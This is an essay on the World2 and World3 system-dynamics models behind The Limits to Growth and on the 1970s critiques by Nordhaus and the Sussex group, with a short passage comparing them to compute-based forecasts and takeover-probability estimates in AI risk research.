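# The 1970s critiques of the World3 model, and whether they apply to models of AI risk

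## What was World3, and what is it being compared with?

World3 is a computer model that simulates how the world's population, industry, farming, natural resources and pollution affect one another from 1900 to 2100. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote it for the Club of Rome, an international association of industrialists, scientists and civil servants. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows (who directed the project), Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, presented the model's results to the general public. It concluded that if the trends of the time continued, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, and the most probable outcome was a sudden fall in population and industrial capacity. Hayes (2012), in *Computation and the Human Predicament*, put the book's sales at 10 million copies. It also drew fierce replies, including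 one longer than the book.

### From the Club of Rome to World3

The Club of Rome grew out of a meeting in April 1968, when thirty people from ten countries gathered in Rome at the urging of Aurelio Peccei, an Italian industrial manager. Its members believed that poverty, pollution, urban sprawl and inflation were interconnected, and that institutions could not solve them by working on one problem at a time. In 1970 they found a method for studying these problems together in the work of the MIT engineer Jay Forrester.

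Forrester began his career in automatic control. In 1956 he moved to MIT's school of management, where he applied feedback, an idea from control engineering, to companies. He explained waves of hiring and layoffs, for example, as the result of managers reacting too late or too strongly to changes in sales. His method, which he named *system dynamics*, simulates a system as stocks, flows, feedback loops and delays. He sketched a model of the world on the flight home from a Club of Rome meeting in 1970 and had a working prototype within weeks.

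That prototype became World2, which Forrester published in *World Dynamics* (1971). It has only five state variables, which are also used in a modern implementation, Wolfram's *World2*: population, pollution, remaining natural resources, capital, and the share of capital that goes to agriculture. Forrester held that even a system this small had to be simulated, because nobody could work out its behaviour by studying its diagram or equations. In his basic run, falling resources ended the growth of industry and population. When he cut resource use by 75 percent from 1970, a pollution crisis occurred instead, according to the captions in Reason's *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*. The economist William Nordhaus attacked World2 in 1973.

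Forrester chose to continue alone. His former student Dennis Meadows assembled a team of seventeen with money from the Volkswagen Foundation, and they acknowledged Forrester's model as the prototype of their own larger one.

### How the model works

World3 has about 150 equations, and only 33 of them keep the physical accounts: twelve for stocks and twenty-one for flows. A *stock* is a quantity that accumulates, such as people, factories or ore in the ground. A *flow* is the rate at which something enters or leaves a stock. The computer moves forward in small steps of time, Δt, and updates each stock V at every step:

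$$V(t+\Delta t) = V(t) + \Delta t \times (\text{inflow} - \text{outflow})$$

In World3, births add to the population and deaths reduce it. Investment adds to industrial capital (factories and machines), and depreciation reduces it as equipment wears out. Nothing adds to the stock of nonrenewable resources, so it can only shrink. World3 treats all of these resources, from oil to building stone, as one generic resource, and it represents pollution with a single variable.

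A *feedback loop* exists wherever a stock affects its own flows. More people have more children, and more factories make more machines for new factories. These two reinforcing loops produce the exponential growth in the model. Other loops counteract growth. For example, a larger population leaves less food per person, which raises the death rate and reduces the population.

Whether growth levels off gently or overshoots its limit depends heavily on delays. In a simulation of the pesticide DDT by Meadows and colleagues, the world starts to reduce its use in 1970, but the amount in fish keeps rising for 11 years and doesn't return to its 1970 level until 1995. People who wait for visible harm before acting can expect the harm to get worse for years afterwards.

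The remaining hundred-odd equations link the stocks to one another. The modellers had far more freedom with these, because no conservation law determines how much longer people live when they eat better. For many of these links, the team drew a curve and stored it as a *lookup table*, a short list of values from which the computer reads off the answer. The table that converts total services per head into health services per head has nine entries. Some curves were based on data. For resource use per head, the team drew an S-shaped curve through the 1970 world average and the American level, which was about seven times higher, and assumed that other countries would follow the American path. They had almost no evidence for the effect of pollution on the length of life, and chose a curve on which ten times the existing pollution does hardly any harm and a hundred times does a great deal.

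Hayes, a columnist who translated the program line by line into another computer language, found more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values in it. He also found choices about the form of the equations that a reader of the book would never notice. For example, World3 multiplies together the effects of food, health services, pollution and crowding on life expectancy. Adding them would have been an equally obvious choice, and the results can differ dramatically.

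### How the standard run collapses

The *standard run* assumes no great change in human values or in the way the world economy had worked since 1900. The simulated population rises from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 3.5 billion in 1970, which roughly matches the historical record. In 1970 about 95 percent of the original resources remain, enough for 250 years at that year's rate of use. But use grows exponentially with industry, so the stock falls steeply in the following decades.

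The damage then spreads through capital. As the good deposits run out, companies need more equipment to extract the same amount of material. Equipment that sits in mines and wells cannot make other machines, so less output is left over for investment. A stripped-down version of the arithmetic shows where this leads. Let K be industrial capital, f the fraction of it that extraction takes up, and ν the capital needed for one unit of yearly output. Output is then K(1 − f)/ν. If society reinvests a share s of its output and equipment lasts L years, capital grows only as long as

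$$\frac{s\,(1-f)}{\nu} > \frac{1}{L}$$

If producing one unit of output takes three units of capital, a quarter of output is reinvested, and equipment lasts twenty years, the capital stock grows by a little over 3 percent a year when none of it is used for extraction. These are illustrative round numbers, not World3's own. When extraction takes 40 percent of capital, investment only just replaces what wears out, and above that share the stock shrinks. In World3, this share, f, rises as the remaining fraction of resources falls, so the model's capital stock eventually starts to shrink.

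Farming and services decline with industry because they have come to depend on its fertilisers, pesticides, hospital equipment and energy. Population keeps rising for a while, since a young population keeps having children even when the average family is small. Then lack of food and medical care drives up the death rate, and the population falls. Growth past what a system can sustain, followed by a sharp drop, is called *overshoot and collapse*. In the standard run, the drop comes around the middle of the twenty-first century.

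### The other runs

Meadows and colleagues knew that their estimate of resources might be wrong, so they doubled it. Then they added one technical remedy after another, most of them starting in the simulated year 1975.

| Run | Assumptions | What ends growth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No major change | Depletion of resources |
| Doubled resources | Twice the resource stock in 1900 | Pollution |
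| "Unlimited" resources | Doubled stock; recycling cuts new material per unit of output to a quarter | Pollution |
| Pollution control | "Unlimited" resources; pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | Shortage of farmland and food |
| Higher yields | Pollution-control run with land yields doubled | Pollution |
| Better birth control | Pollution-control run with only wanted births | Food shortage, about 20 years later |
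| All remedies together | Recycling, pollution control, doubled yields, birth control | Falling food production, depletion and pollution at once |

Growth ended before 2100 in every case, and the authors concluded that collapse was the basic behaviour of the world system. They argued that each remedy raises one limit but leaves the two reinforcing loops running, so population and industry grow to the next limit and overshoot it because of the delays. They also argued that the pattern of loops mattered much more than the exact numbers, because different numbers would change the date of a collapse but would not prevent it.

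The model settled down only when the modellers stopped growth itself. Holding population constant was not enough, because industry kept growing and used up the resources. When they also held capital constant from 1990 and added recycling, pollution control, soil care and longer-lasting equipment, the model reached a steady state with an average income about three times that of the world in 1970. In a variant with gentler limits on growth, waiting until 2000 to impose them used up about as many resources in 25 years as acting in 1975 would have used in 125.

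The sequence of technical runs has a weakness: growth in the model is continuous, while most of the remedies are applied only once. If pollution per unit of output is cut fourfold, output can double twice before total pollution returns to its earlier level, and pollution then keeps rising. A later crisis therefore follows almost arithmetically from combining a one-time improvement with an economy that keeps doubling. The runs in the table cannot show whether improvement in the real world happens once or continues.

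### Were the runs predictions?

*The Limits to Growth*, the book that presented World3's results, says several times that the model's runs are not forecasts. It calls them predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word", and its graphs omit the vertical scales to discourage readers from taking values off them. The book compares the runs to predicting the path of a ball thrown into the air. Anyone can say that the ball will rise, slow down and fall, without knowing how high it will go or where it will land.

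Elsewhere they wrote much more confidently. They said that without a major change in the present system, "population and industrial growth will certainly stop within the ...". They felt safe saying this because they had chosen the optimistic figure in every doubtful case and had left out wars and epidemics. They did not expect later revisions of the model to alter their broad conclusions.

The two positions are compatible up to a point, since a claim about the shape of a curve is weaker than a claim about its height in a given year. But a claim about shape is still a forecast, and "certainly" and a deadline make it a strong one. The modellers also wrote that whatever validity the model had lasted only until growth ended and collapse began, because people would then change their behaviour in ways that nobody knew how to model. On that view, the runs can show that growth stops, but the steep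 fall afterwards, which made the book famous, lies outside the range that the modellers were prepared to defend. Hayes adds that they offered their work as a guide to policy, whatever they called it. In the 1970s, for example, Forrester recommended to a congressional committee that governments curtail investment in industry and food production to slow population growth.

### Some terms for judging a model

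Three technical terms are central to the dispute over World3. A *parameter* is a number that modellers set by measurement or judgement instead of having the model calculate it, such as the 250-year supply of resources. *Calibration* means choosing parameters so that a model reproduces known data, as when the team made the curve for resource use pass through the 1970 figures. In a *sensitivity analysis*, modellers change parameters to see how much the conclusion changes. The team tried several curves for the effect of pollution on lifespan, found that the model's general behaviour hardly changed, and kept a cautious curve.

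*Validation* means testing a model against data that its builders did not use. Herrington (2022) describes one attempt, a 2020 comparison of World3's scenarios with what had happened over recent decades. A *backcast* runs a model from a past date to see whether it reproduces history. World3 starts in 1900, so its first seventy years are a backcast, and its builders reported general agreement with the record. This agreement counts as validation only if they did not use that record to build the model, and in places they seem to have used it. For instance, the effect of health services on life expectancy switches from one lookup table to another in 1940.

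Forrester used the word "validation" more loosely. In a paper with a student, which Hayes quotes, he said its ultimate objective was confidence in a model's usefulness as a basis for changing policy. Modelers could meet that standard by persuading people, without any new data.

### The AI models

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence now also have to model a future with no close precedent. Many of them begin with *compute*, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A *compute-anchored forecast* starts from an estimate of how much compute some level of ability would require, then uses the growth of compute to estimate when developers might reach that level. A *takeover probability* is an estimate of the chance that AI systems permanently disempower humanity,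 which researchers usually calculate by multiplying the probabilities they judge for several steps. Like World3, both depend partly on numbers that someone had to judge. Economists in the 1970s complained that World3's numbers did not come from data, and that its builders had left out substitution, prices and continuing technical progress. The question is whether those complaints apply fairly to the AI models.

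## What did Nordhaus mean by "measurement without data"?

William Nordhaus, then an economist at Yale, attacked Forrester's World2, not World3, in "World dynamics: measurement without data" (Nordhaus, 1973), published in the *Economic Journal*. In an interview for *On Growth* (Oltmans, 1974), he said he chose World2 because only that model was generally available. Forrester, also interviewed for the book, said that several research groups had received a draft of World3 in the spring of 1972, and that *The Limits to Growth* had essentially the same message as his own *World Dynamics*.

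Nordhaus's charges against World2 do not all apply equally to World3. In *Lethal Model 2* (1992), a review of the sequel the modellers published twenty years after the original, Nordhaus repeated two of them against both editions. He said the modellers had ruled out continuing technical progress and had not let plentiful inputs replace scarce ones. His criticism of the data was milder. He complained that the team had not estimated its behavioural equations statistically, but granted that it seemed to have fitted some of them, such as the population equation, to available figures. He also praised its careful documentation. In *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (Resilience, 2018), Ugo Bardi, a physical chemist who has written a book defending the modellers, treats this as a retreat. It may partly be one, but Nordhaus made the harsh charge about World2 and the milder one about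 World3, whose team had done more work on its numbers.

### A title turned round

The subtitle reverses the title of an older book review, Koopmans's *Measurement Without Theory* (1947). The book was *Measuring Business Cycles* (1946), a statistical study of booms and slumps by the economists Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell. They divided each cycle into nine stages, averaged the figures for each stage, and recorded which series turned early and which turned late. To check whether cycles had changed over time, they used seven series, from pig iron production to railway share prices. Koopmans objected that the book contained "not a single demand or supply schedule", nor any other explicit equation for how people behave. He argued that without some idea of what causes the fluctuations, Burns and Mitchell had no good grounds for choosing one series over another.

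Nordhaus had the opposite complaint. Forrester had equations for everything, but Nordhaus could find no observations behind them. His verdict, quoted in Resilience, resembles Koopmans's, perhaps unintentionally: "Not a single relationship or variable is drawn from actual data or empirical studies."

### Forty-three variables and no data

Nordhaus counted 43 variables in World2, connected by 22 non-linear relationships (curves) and several linear ones. He told Oltmans that *World Dynamics* did not refer to a single scientific study. Nordhaus argued that until somebody tested the model, it might as well describe an ant colony or life on Mars. He objected both that Forrester had not calibrated the curves and that nobody had validated the resulting model.

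Bardi replies that Forrester did calibrate the model to history, within limits, and left the historical figures off his graphs for clarity. He also points out that Nordhaus's sentence covers relationships and variables but not constants, and he infers that Nordhaus knew some constants came from real data. If so, the sentence was too strong. But the main dispute is about the shapes of the 22 curves, which a few constants based on real data would not settle.

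Bardi then compares Forrester with Isaac Newton, who thought of a plausible law of gravitation first and adjusted its constant to fit the planets afterwards. By that standard, he argues, one could accuse Newton of measurement without data. Koopmans had used the same history, but his account supports Nordhaus. Johannes Kepler had already condensed years of careful planetary measurements into laws of motion, and those laws followed from Newton's theory, so the theory had to pass a demanding test that Newton had not set himself. Forrester's book did not print historical data beside the simulated curves, so readers could not make even a rough check. Koopmans wanted measurement and theory to proceed together, and by that standard *World Dynamics* fell short as much as *Measuring Business Cycles* did.

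Forrester's defence was that he had data of another kind. He told Oltmans that the most important input to a system dynamics model was descriptive information, meaning what people have seen of the pressures on a system and the responses to them. He thought that people are mostly right about the separate parts of a social system but go wrong when they try to predict how the parts will behave together, which the computer could work out for them. He also thought a model could include psychological influences if the modeller chose a scale for them and used it consistently, though he conceded that the scale was arbitrary.

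This is a reasonable defence of the direction of an effect, since nobody needs a regression to know that starvation raises the death rate. It is a much weaker defence of the size of an effect. Knowing that pollution shortens lives doesn't tell an observer how many years a given amount of pollution takes away, and the 22 curves required that kind of number. System dynamicists later conceded much of this. In a 2002 passage that Bardi himself quotes, John Sterman called it "sloppy and lazy" to ignore numerical data or to avoid statistical tools where they are appropriate. Allen (1975) assessed both books in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, published by the research institute RAND, and concluded that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated the case for their model.

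The two sides also disagreed about what would count as evidence. Myrtveit (2005), in *The World Model Controversy*, classed the debate as mixed, meaning that it concerned facts, theories, principles and values together. Cassen and Cointe (2022), in *From The Limits to Growth to Greenhouse Gas Emissions Pathways*, a history of global computer models, found that Nordhaus and Forrester did not understand each other. Nordhaus, for example, said he would use standard economic terms instead of Forrester's, which he found vague and confusing.

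### Four times the pig iron

Another charge concerned *returns to scale*, the change in output when all inputs grow in the same proportion. If a firm builds a second blast furnace identical to the first and supplies it from a second, identical ore field, it should get about twice the iron. Nordhaus said that in World2 it would get four times as much. This happens whenever a modeller multiplies two inputs together without adjustment. Let K be capital, R resources and c a constant:

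$$Y = cKR \quad\Rightarrow\quad c(2K)(2R) = 4Y$$

Economists usually write the relation as $Y = cK^{a}R^{1-a}$, with a between zero and one, so that doubling both inputs doubles output.

Bardi answers that Nordhaus looked at one equation in isolation, and that its interaction with the others ensures correct returns to scale. He is right that the sentence he quotes doesn't show what the full model does, but his own argument is incomplete. Returns to scale depend on what this year's capital and ore can produce together, and feedback changes only how much capital and ore the simulated world will have next year. To answer the criticism, Bardi would have to name something else in the same year's calculation that cancels the extra output, and he doesn't.

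The charge of exaggerated returns has less force against World3. In simplified form, the model's output is K(1 − f)/ν, so doubling capital, K, doubles output. Extra ore raises output only by lowering f, the share of capital used for extraction. For doubled capital to yield four times the output, f would also have to fall far enough to double (1 − f), for example from 60 percent to 20 percent. When extraction uses only 5 percent of capital, even ore that took no capital to extract would raise output by little more than 5 percent. Exaggerated returns could therefore appear only late in a run, when ore is scarce. Nordhaus left this charge out of his 1992 list of the main shortcomings.

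### A world without inventions

Nordhaus also said that Forrester had allowed for no technical progress. He cited studies by economists John Kendrick and Edward Denison, which found that output per unit of labour, capital, land and natural resources combined had risen by between one and a half and three percent a year for the previous hundred years. Compounded from 1970 to 2100, those rates would raise output from the same inputs about 7-fold at the low end and about 47-fold at the high end. Nobody knows whether they would last that long, but a rate of zero is also a far-reaching assumption.

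Forrester was surprised by this criticism. He pointed out to Oltmans that *World Dynamics* counts education and research results as part of capital. He argued that one variable could stand for both knowledge and machines because both help to produce more of their own kind and both decay, knowledge because each generation has to learn afresh what the last one knew.

So Nordhaus was wrong to suggest that World2 had no place for knowledge. But Forrester's answer doesn't meet the main objection. He listed three uses of his combined variable: it raises the standard of living, makes capital accumulation more efficient and increases farm yields. The list leaves out getting more from a tonne of ore and producing the same goods with less pollution, which are the kinds of progress that would postpone or prevent the crises in his runs. Folding knowledge into capital also means that knowledge shrinks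 along with the machines when investment fails, which is when it would be most useful.

Nordhaus extended the complaint to prices and politics. In a passage that Cassen and Cointe quote, he wrote that in Forrester's model "human society is a population of insentient beings". As ore runs out, prices don't rise, firms don't economise or recycle, and governments don't step in. Forrester replied that a price only determines who gets the remaining supply and cannot put more ore into the ground. He added that the model already represented the higher cost of working poor deposits as extra physical effort. That reply accounts for the cost of scarcity but not for the incentive it gives people to use something else, which was Nordhaus's point. World2 had a single pool of resources, enough for four hundred years at the current rate of use. Nordhaus thought this was far too large for natural gas and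 far too small for the materials of nuclear fusion, which he regarded as practically unlimited.

### What happened when he changed the assumptions

Nordhaus thought World2 was virtually impossible to understand, so he built a simplified version and did his sensitivity analysis on that instead. When he replaced rapid population growth with zero growth or a slight decline, the model produced greater affluence than the world had ever seen. Cassen and Cointe report that small changes in the rate of technical progress also altered the model's behaviour and could even remove the collapse.

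These results count against any claim that the system's structure leads to collapse whatever the numbers, because one reasonable set of numbers that avoids collapse refutes it. They are much weaker evidence about the actual future. The United States was approaching zero population growth, but Nordhaus had not estimated such a relation for the world. He admitted to Oltmans that nobody could say for sure how fast technology had to improve to make the system viable, though in 1992 he derived a threshold for a simple growth model.

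He went too far when he told Oltmans that stabilising population would relieve all the growing pains in World3. The model had still run down its resources when only population was held constant.

The exercise also reflected a disagreement about what models are for. Nordhaus and his Yale colleague James Tobin had studied population, resources and technology in models of one or two equations, fitted to American data. Nordhaus preferred models small enough to understand, whereas Forrester relied on the computer to work out what a person could not. Both approaches had merit, but a model that nobody can follow needs more outside testing than a simple one, and World2 had received hardly any.

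### Forrester's reply

Forrester, Low and Mass (1974) answered Nordhaus in *The debate on World dynamics*, published in a different journal, *Policy Sciences*. Bardi states as fact that the editor of the *Economic Journal* had refused to print Forrester's rebuttal, but this is unproven. In an excerpt from his own 2011 book that follows, Bardi says more cautiously that no record shows Forrester asking the journal for space, and that a refusal "seems probable". Forrester told Oltmans that he had written a reply and would give it to anyone who requested it. He didn't mention a journal, but that isn't evidence either way, because Nordhaus's review had not yet appeared in print.

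In the same interview he accused Nordhaus of mistaking a function for its derivative, misreading units, inventing variables and misusing data. He said every point in the review rested on gross error. The best-documented part of the dispute is about population.

### The birth-rate graph

Nordhaus thought Forrester had revived the theory of Thomas Malthus, in which higher incomes make the population grow until everyone is back at the edge of starvation. He said almost every empirical study had found that population growth declines with affluence. He plotted figures for several countries against their national product, and the trend ran opposite to the curve he drew for what he took to be Forrester's assumption.

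The curve showed one relationship in the model, which was how population responds to non-food consumption when crowding, pollution and food per head stay the same. Forrester objected that Nordhaus had compared it with data from countries where these other factors had not stayed the same.

Some simple algebra shows that this objection is sound. Let n be the growth rate of population, m the material standard of living and c crowding. Suppose that

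$$n = a + bm - dc$$

where b and d are positive. Nordhaus's curve shows only b, the effect of m alone, and it slopes upwards. Now suppose that crowding increases with living standards, so that $c = c_0 + km$. Substituting gives

$$n = (a - dc_0) + (b - dk)\,m$$

If dk is larger than b, the data slope downwards even though b is positive. For instance, with b = 0.5, d = 1 and k = 0.8, the observed slope is −0.3. World2 does not simply add its influences, but there too, data that fall with income cannot by themselves refute a curve that rises with income when everything else is held equal.

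So Forrester is right about method, but it is less clear that the variables Nordhaus held fixed can explain the data. Food makes the data harder for Forrester to explain, since people in richer countries eat better, and better-fed populations grow faster in the world models. That leaves only crowding and pollution as explanations. Crowding is a poor explanation of differences between countries, because the United States was far richer than India and much less densely populated.

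Some of the disagreement may also come from the word "birth". Forrester's reply refers to the *net* birth rate, meaning births minus deaths, and Nordhaus talked to Oltmans about population growth, which is the same if migration is ignored. Bardi refers simply to birth rates when describing the graphs. As a country develops, the birth rate and the net birth rate can move in opposite directions. The figures below are invented, but they follow the pattern demographers call the demographic transition.

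| Country | Births per 1,000 people | Deaths per 1,000 people | Growth per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 45 | 35 | 10 |
| Middle-income | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Rich | 15 | 10 | 5 |

From poor to middle-income countries, births fall, but deaths fall faster, so population growth speeds up. An upward curve is right over that range. From middle-income to rich countries, population growth falls, as Nordhaus said. The evidence favours Nordhaus over this second range, which mattered more for Forrester's conclusion because he was simulating a world that kept getting richer until it hit a limit.

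Forrester and his co-authors then ran the whole model and plotted its birth rates against national product. The result had the same general shape as the historical data, and Bardi says that Myrtveit later reached the same conclusion. This shows that World2 does not contradict the data in the way Nordhaus claimed, but it is weak support for the model. World2 has a single region, so its points trace one world through time, while Nordhaus's figures came from several countries. Many other models could produce a falling curve, including one in which parents want fewer children as they grow richer and crowding has no effect.

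The World3 team later moved closer to Nordhaus's view on this question. For the 1992 sequel, it lowered the model's birth rates and desired family size to reflect population changes since 1972. Nordhaus noted that the results hardly changed. In the new baseline run, food per head still fell by 40 percent in three decades, and population dropped by more than half by the end of the twenty-first century.

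## What happened when the Sussex group reran the models?

Nordhaus experimented on a simplified copy of World2, but a group at the University of Sussex obtained the technical papers behind World3 and reran the models. They belonged to the Science Policy Research Unit, which studied how research and technology affect society, and many of them were not economists. Sam Cole was a mathematical physicist, Robert Curnow a mathematician and Harvey Simmons a political scientist. Marie Jahoda, who chaired the project, was a social psychologist. She edited the results with Cole, Christopher Freeman and Keith Pavitt.

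In July 1972, a few months after *The Limits to Growth* appeared, Donella and Dennis Meadows visited Sussex and gave the group their technical reports. According to MacNeil (2025), in *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity*, a critical history of the unit, Dennis Meadows left with the impression that the group broadly agreed with him. Less than a year later, thirteen of its researchers published fourteen chapters of criticism as *Thinking about the Future* in Britain. The American edition, *Models of Doom* (Cole, Freeman and colleagues, 1973), included a 24-page reply by the *Limits* team. The early access mattered because most other critics had only the popular book to work from. The modellers did not publish their full documentation until 1974, as Hecox (1976) pointed out in *Limits to Growth Revisited*.

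### Where the numbers came from

Cole looked for the data behind World2 and reported that "the only real data" Forrester appeared to have used were the figures for world population in 1900 and 1970 (quoted in eoinaldo's Substack essay *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*). This is close to Nordhaus's charge of measurement without data. World3 had about three times as many equations, but Cole thought the data behind them were no better. He and Curnow did not blame Meadows's team for that, and hoped the project would encourage people to collect better statistics.

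Freeman and Pierre-André Julien examined World3's capital sector, and their later account, *Malthus in, Malthus out?* (1974), lists the constants the sector depends on. Industrial equipment lasts 14 years and service equipment 18. Industry needs three units of capital for each unit of yearly output, and services need one. People consume 43 percent of industrial output. The modellers took the equipment lifetimes from a single year, 1967, and the capital ratios from an American study, although the economist Simon Kuznets had found industrial ratios from 2 to 8 even among the most industrialised countries. They based the division of investment among industry, farming and services on a comparison of 58 non-communist countries in 1968. This assumes that a poor country, as it grows, will come to invest as richer countries already do. Julien and Freeman objected that the United States had not followed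 England's path in the Industrial Revolution.

The team settled some of these numbers, such as the 14-year equipment lifetime, by seeing how the model behaved. When Meadows tried 21 years, World3 collapsed in 1970, so he concluded that 14 was probably right. About 7.1 percent of equipment wears out each year with a 14-year lifetime and about 4.8 percent with a 21-year lifetime, so the longer lifetime adds 2.4 percentage points to the yearly growth of capital. Compounded from 1900 to 1970, and ignoring all feedback, that gives about five times as much industry, which uses up more ore and creates more pollution.

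Rejecting a 21-year lifetime for capital because the world had not collapsed is legitimate calibration, but the same history cannot also be used to test the model. Julien and Freeman were unfair to find it odd that Meadows later recommended longer-lasting goods. He recommended them for a world that had stopped adding to its capital, where longer lifetimes would reduce replacement without speeding up growth.

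The Sussex group's more serious finding, from sensitivity analysis, was that the most doubtful parameters were often those that most affected the outcome. The model's results depended far more on capital and natural resources than on its other sectors. Julien and Freeman considered the resource sector very weak, unlike the population sector, and found many gaps in the capital sector.

In the pollution chapter, Pauline Marstrand and Craig Sinclair objected to the single pollution variable. Smoke over one city and a pesticide spread through the oceans call for different remedies, and people tend to act on the local problem first. They argued that combining all kinds of pollution drew attention away from "urgent, and still soluble problems". Cole and Curnow went further and called any assumed relationship between pollution, farming and industry arbitrary, because no firm evidence existed. MacNeil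 thinks they exaggerated, since the Sussex group agreed that pollution does harm. Nobody knew, though, how much pollution the planet could absorb.

### Growth until at least 2150

Meadows's team had argued that correcting one number would not help, because easing the problem in one sector would cause a crisis in another. Cole and Curnow tested this on World3 by changing several sectors at once. They assumed that new technology would open up ocean resources, that goods would last longer, and that recycling, pollution control and food production would keep improving. In the model, population then kept growing until at least 2150, 50 years past the end of the *Limits* runs.

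*Limits* had also combined all its remedies in one run, which still ended in collapse. The main difference is that *Limits* applied most remedies once, whereas the Sussex group assumed continuous progress. Freeman wrote that progress of this kind in every part of the model had "the effect of indefinitely postponing the catastrophes", but the graph ends in 2200, so it cannot show that the postponement is indefinite.

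For resources, it is possible to work out how much progress this takes. Suppose that output grows at a rate r each year, while the material used for each unit of output falls at a rate g. If u is resource use in 1970, use t years later is

$$u\,e^{(r-g)t}$$

When g is larger than r, yearly use shrinks, and all future use adds up to u/(g − r). World3's stock in 1970 was 250 times that year's use, so it lasts for ever if

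$$\frac{u}{g-r} \le 250\,u \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad g - r \ge 0.4\%\ \text{a year}$$

If output grows by 3 percent a year, material use per unit of output must therefore fall by 3.4 percent a year. A fall of just under 2.7 percent a year is enough if the stock only has to last until 2150. New discoveries lower these figures, and the extra equipment needed to work poor deposits raises them. In either case, technology has to come close to matching growth every year for as long as growth lasts.

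The *Limits* team made much the same point in their reply, saying it is no surprise that growth can continue exponentially once a modeller adds technologies that improve exponentially. This is fair, but the one-time remedies in their own runs had determined the result just as surely. Neither set of runs could show how fast technology would actually improve.

Their stronger objection concerned the cost and delay of new technology. They accused the Sussex group of viewing technology "as a cost free, purely beneficial, miraculous force", and said they could not do the same. In their view, society decides which technologies to develop, they arrive late and unevenly, and some do harm. World3 already included improvements in health care, birth control, farming, and resource discovery and substitution. The team left recycling and pollution control for the user to switch on, because it did not think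 these were established enough to spread by themselves.

The Sussex group conceded that some of its changes "could be criticised as being over-optimistic" but defended them as a counterweight to pessimistic ones. It thought it reasonable to expect fusion to provide almost inexhaustible cheap energy within thirty years, and expected oil sands and shale to fill the gap if fusion took longer. MacNeil notes that the group was inconsistent in demanding precise data for the relationships in World3 and then adding rates of progress that nobody had measured. This inconsistency doesn't make World3's numbers more reliable, but it does make the run to 2150 a poor forecast, though the run still shows what the model does under other assumptions.

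Jahoda objected instead that World3 left out "purposeful adaptive processes", meaning that people notice a danger and change their laws, habits and machines because of it (an *adaptive response*). Steady technical progress continues at the same rate whether or not anything is going wrong, so adding it to a model does not test her claim. To test it, a modeller would have to make people's efforts depend on the danger, so that pollution control, for example, speeds up as pollution rises.

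Hecox, an economist who surveyed the debate in 1976, agreed that World3 contained no such process, but he thought the critics had not justified ignoring the time it takes to recognise a problem. *Limits* had built its case on problems that are noticed too late, such as the DDT in fish. An adaptive response prevents a collapse only if it starts early enough and works faster than the damage grows. Jahoda argued, correctly, that people had often changed course dramatically in the past, but her argument does not establish how quickly they do it.

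### Running the models backwards

The group ran the models in reverse, because a model that can calculate the world's future from its present should also be able to calculate its past. One backward run produced a larger population in 1880 than the world had in the 1970s. Cole and Curnow published an analysis in *Nature* in May 1973. Its title refers to Forrester's *World Dynamics*, so the 1880 figure probably comes from World2, though eoinaldo reports that the analysis also covered World3.

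Meadows objected that running the model backwards was meaningless because it reversed the sense of every parameter, so that deaths, for instance, would increase the population. Cole and Curnow answered that a model with no randomness can run backwards without any such change. They were right on this point. Deaths increase the total in a backward run only because calculating last year's population from this year's means adding back the people who died and subtracting those who were born.

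A better objection is that small errors grow when a model like this runs backwards. Take a stock of pollution x with a constant inflow a, from which nature removes a fraction 1/T each year:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a - \frac{x}{T}$$

The stock settles at aT. If it starts slightly above or below that level, the difference shrinks by a factor of $e^{t/T}$ over t years. When the model runs backward, the difference grows by the same factor. With T at ten years, an error of 1 percent becomes 7 percent after twenty years backward, and after seventy years it is eleven times the size of the stock itself. Running the model forward removes almost all the effect of the starting value, so nobody can reliably recover that value from the final one.

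Wolfram shows the problem in World2 itself by running the model forward from 1900 to 2100 and then backward, so the backward run can be checked against a known path. The backward run matches that path for a few years and then diverges, even with errors held to about one part in ten billion. The instability after a simulated collapse need not be as severe as the instability before 1900. Still, a backward run can produce an absurd past even when the forward model is sound, so Turner (2014), who defends World3, is right that a model doesn't have to run backward to run forward properly.

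The 1880 result does show a narrower problem with Forrester's starting values for 1900. In a model without chance, only one past leads exactly to those values, so if that past is impossible, the values do not fit together perfectly under his own equations. Slightly different values might have had a reasonable past. *Anomalies and Social Experience* (Bloomfield, 1985) later used the dispute as a case study in the sociology of science, comparing how the two sides dealt with the odd results with how mathematicians treat counterexamples.

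A fairer test is to start the model earlier and run it forward, since errors then have no special tendency to grow out of control. When the Sussex group started in 1850 instead of 1900, the model collapsed in 1970. eoinaldo does not name the model but discusses the run alongside "Forrester's guesswork", which suggests World2. How damaging this result is depends on the starting values. Apart from policy switches, World2's equations depend on the current stocks and not on the date. If a modeller simply gives the 1900 stocks the date 1850, everything happens fifty years sooner, including World2's early twenty-first-century collapse, which moves to around 1970, and we learn nothing about the model. If the run used estimates of the actual stocks in 1850, it was a real failure, because the simulated world grew much faster than the real one.

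The same caution applies to a later claim by the writer Kevin Kelly, which eoinaldo repeats, that World3 collapses after about a century if it starts in 1600 or 1800. But Donella Meadows accepted part of the criticism, acknowledging that the model could not take the world through the Industrial Revolution to whatever came after it. World3 models industrial society using relationships seen in the twentieth century. If those relationships did not hold in 1800, they may not all hold in 2050.

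### "Malthus in, Malthus out"

The Sussex group's best-known phrase adapts the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out". Julien and Freeman explained that modellers who choose clearly pessimistic data and parameters can only get pessimistic results, and that fixed relationships strengthen the effect.

The first half of the charge is hard to reconcile with the team's statement that it chose the optimistic figure in every doubtful case. The equipment lifetime shows why both sides could be sincere. A longer lifetime brings the collapse forward in World3, although it looks optimistic because durable machines benefit their owners. The second half of the charge is stronger. World3 contained no mechanism by which people respond to an approaching crisis, so even generous starting figures led to an overshoot.

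Some chapters attributed the assumptions to the modellers' outlook. Freeman wrote that the neutrality of a computer model was "as illusory as it is persuasive", and that readers of any social model should look for its political bias. Simmons wrote that the *Limits* authors offered apocalyptic visions with a "glittering image of utopia" behind them. Other passages suggested that the modellers served the interests of a global elite, since a halt to growth would hurt the poor most. Turner regards these chapters as ideological attacks on the modellers themselves.

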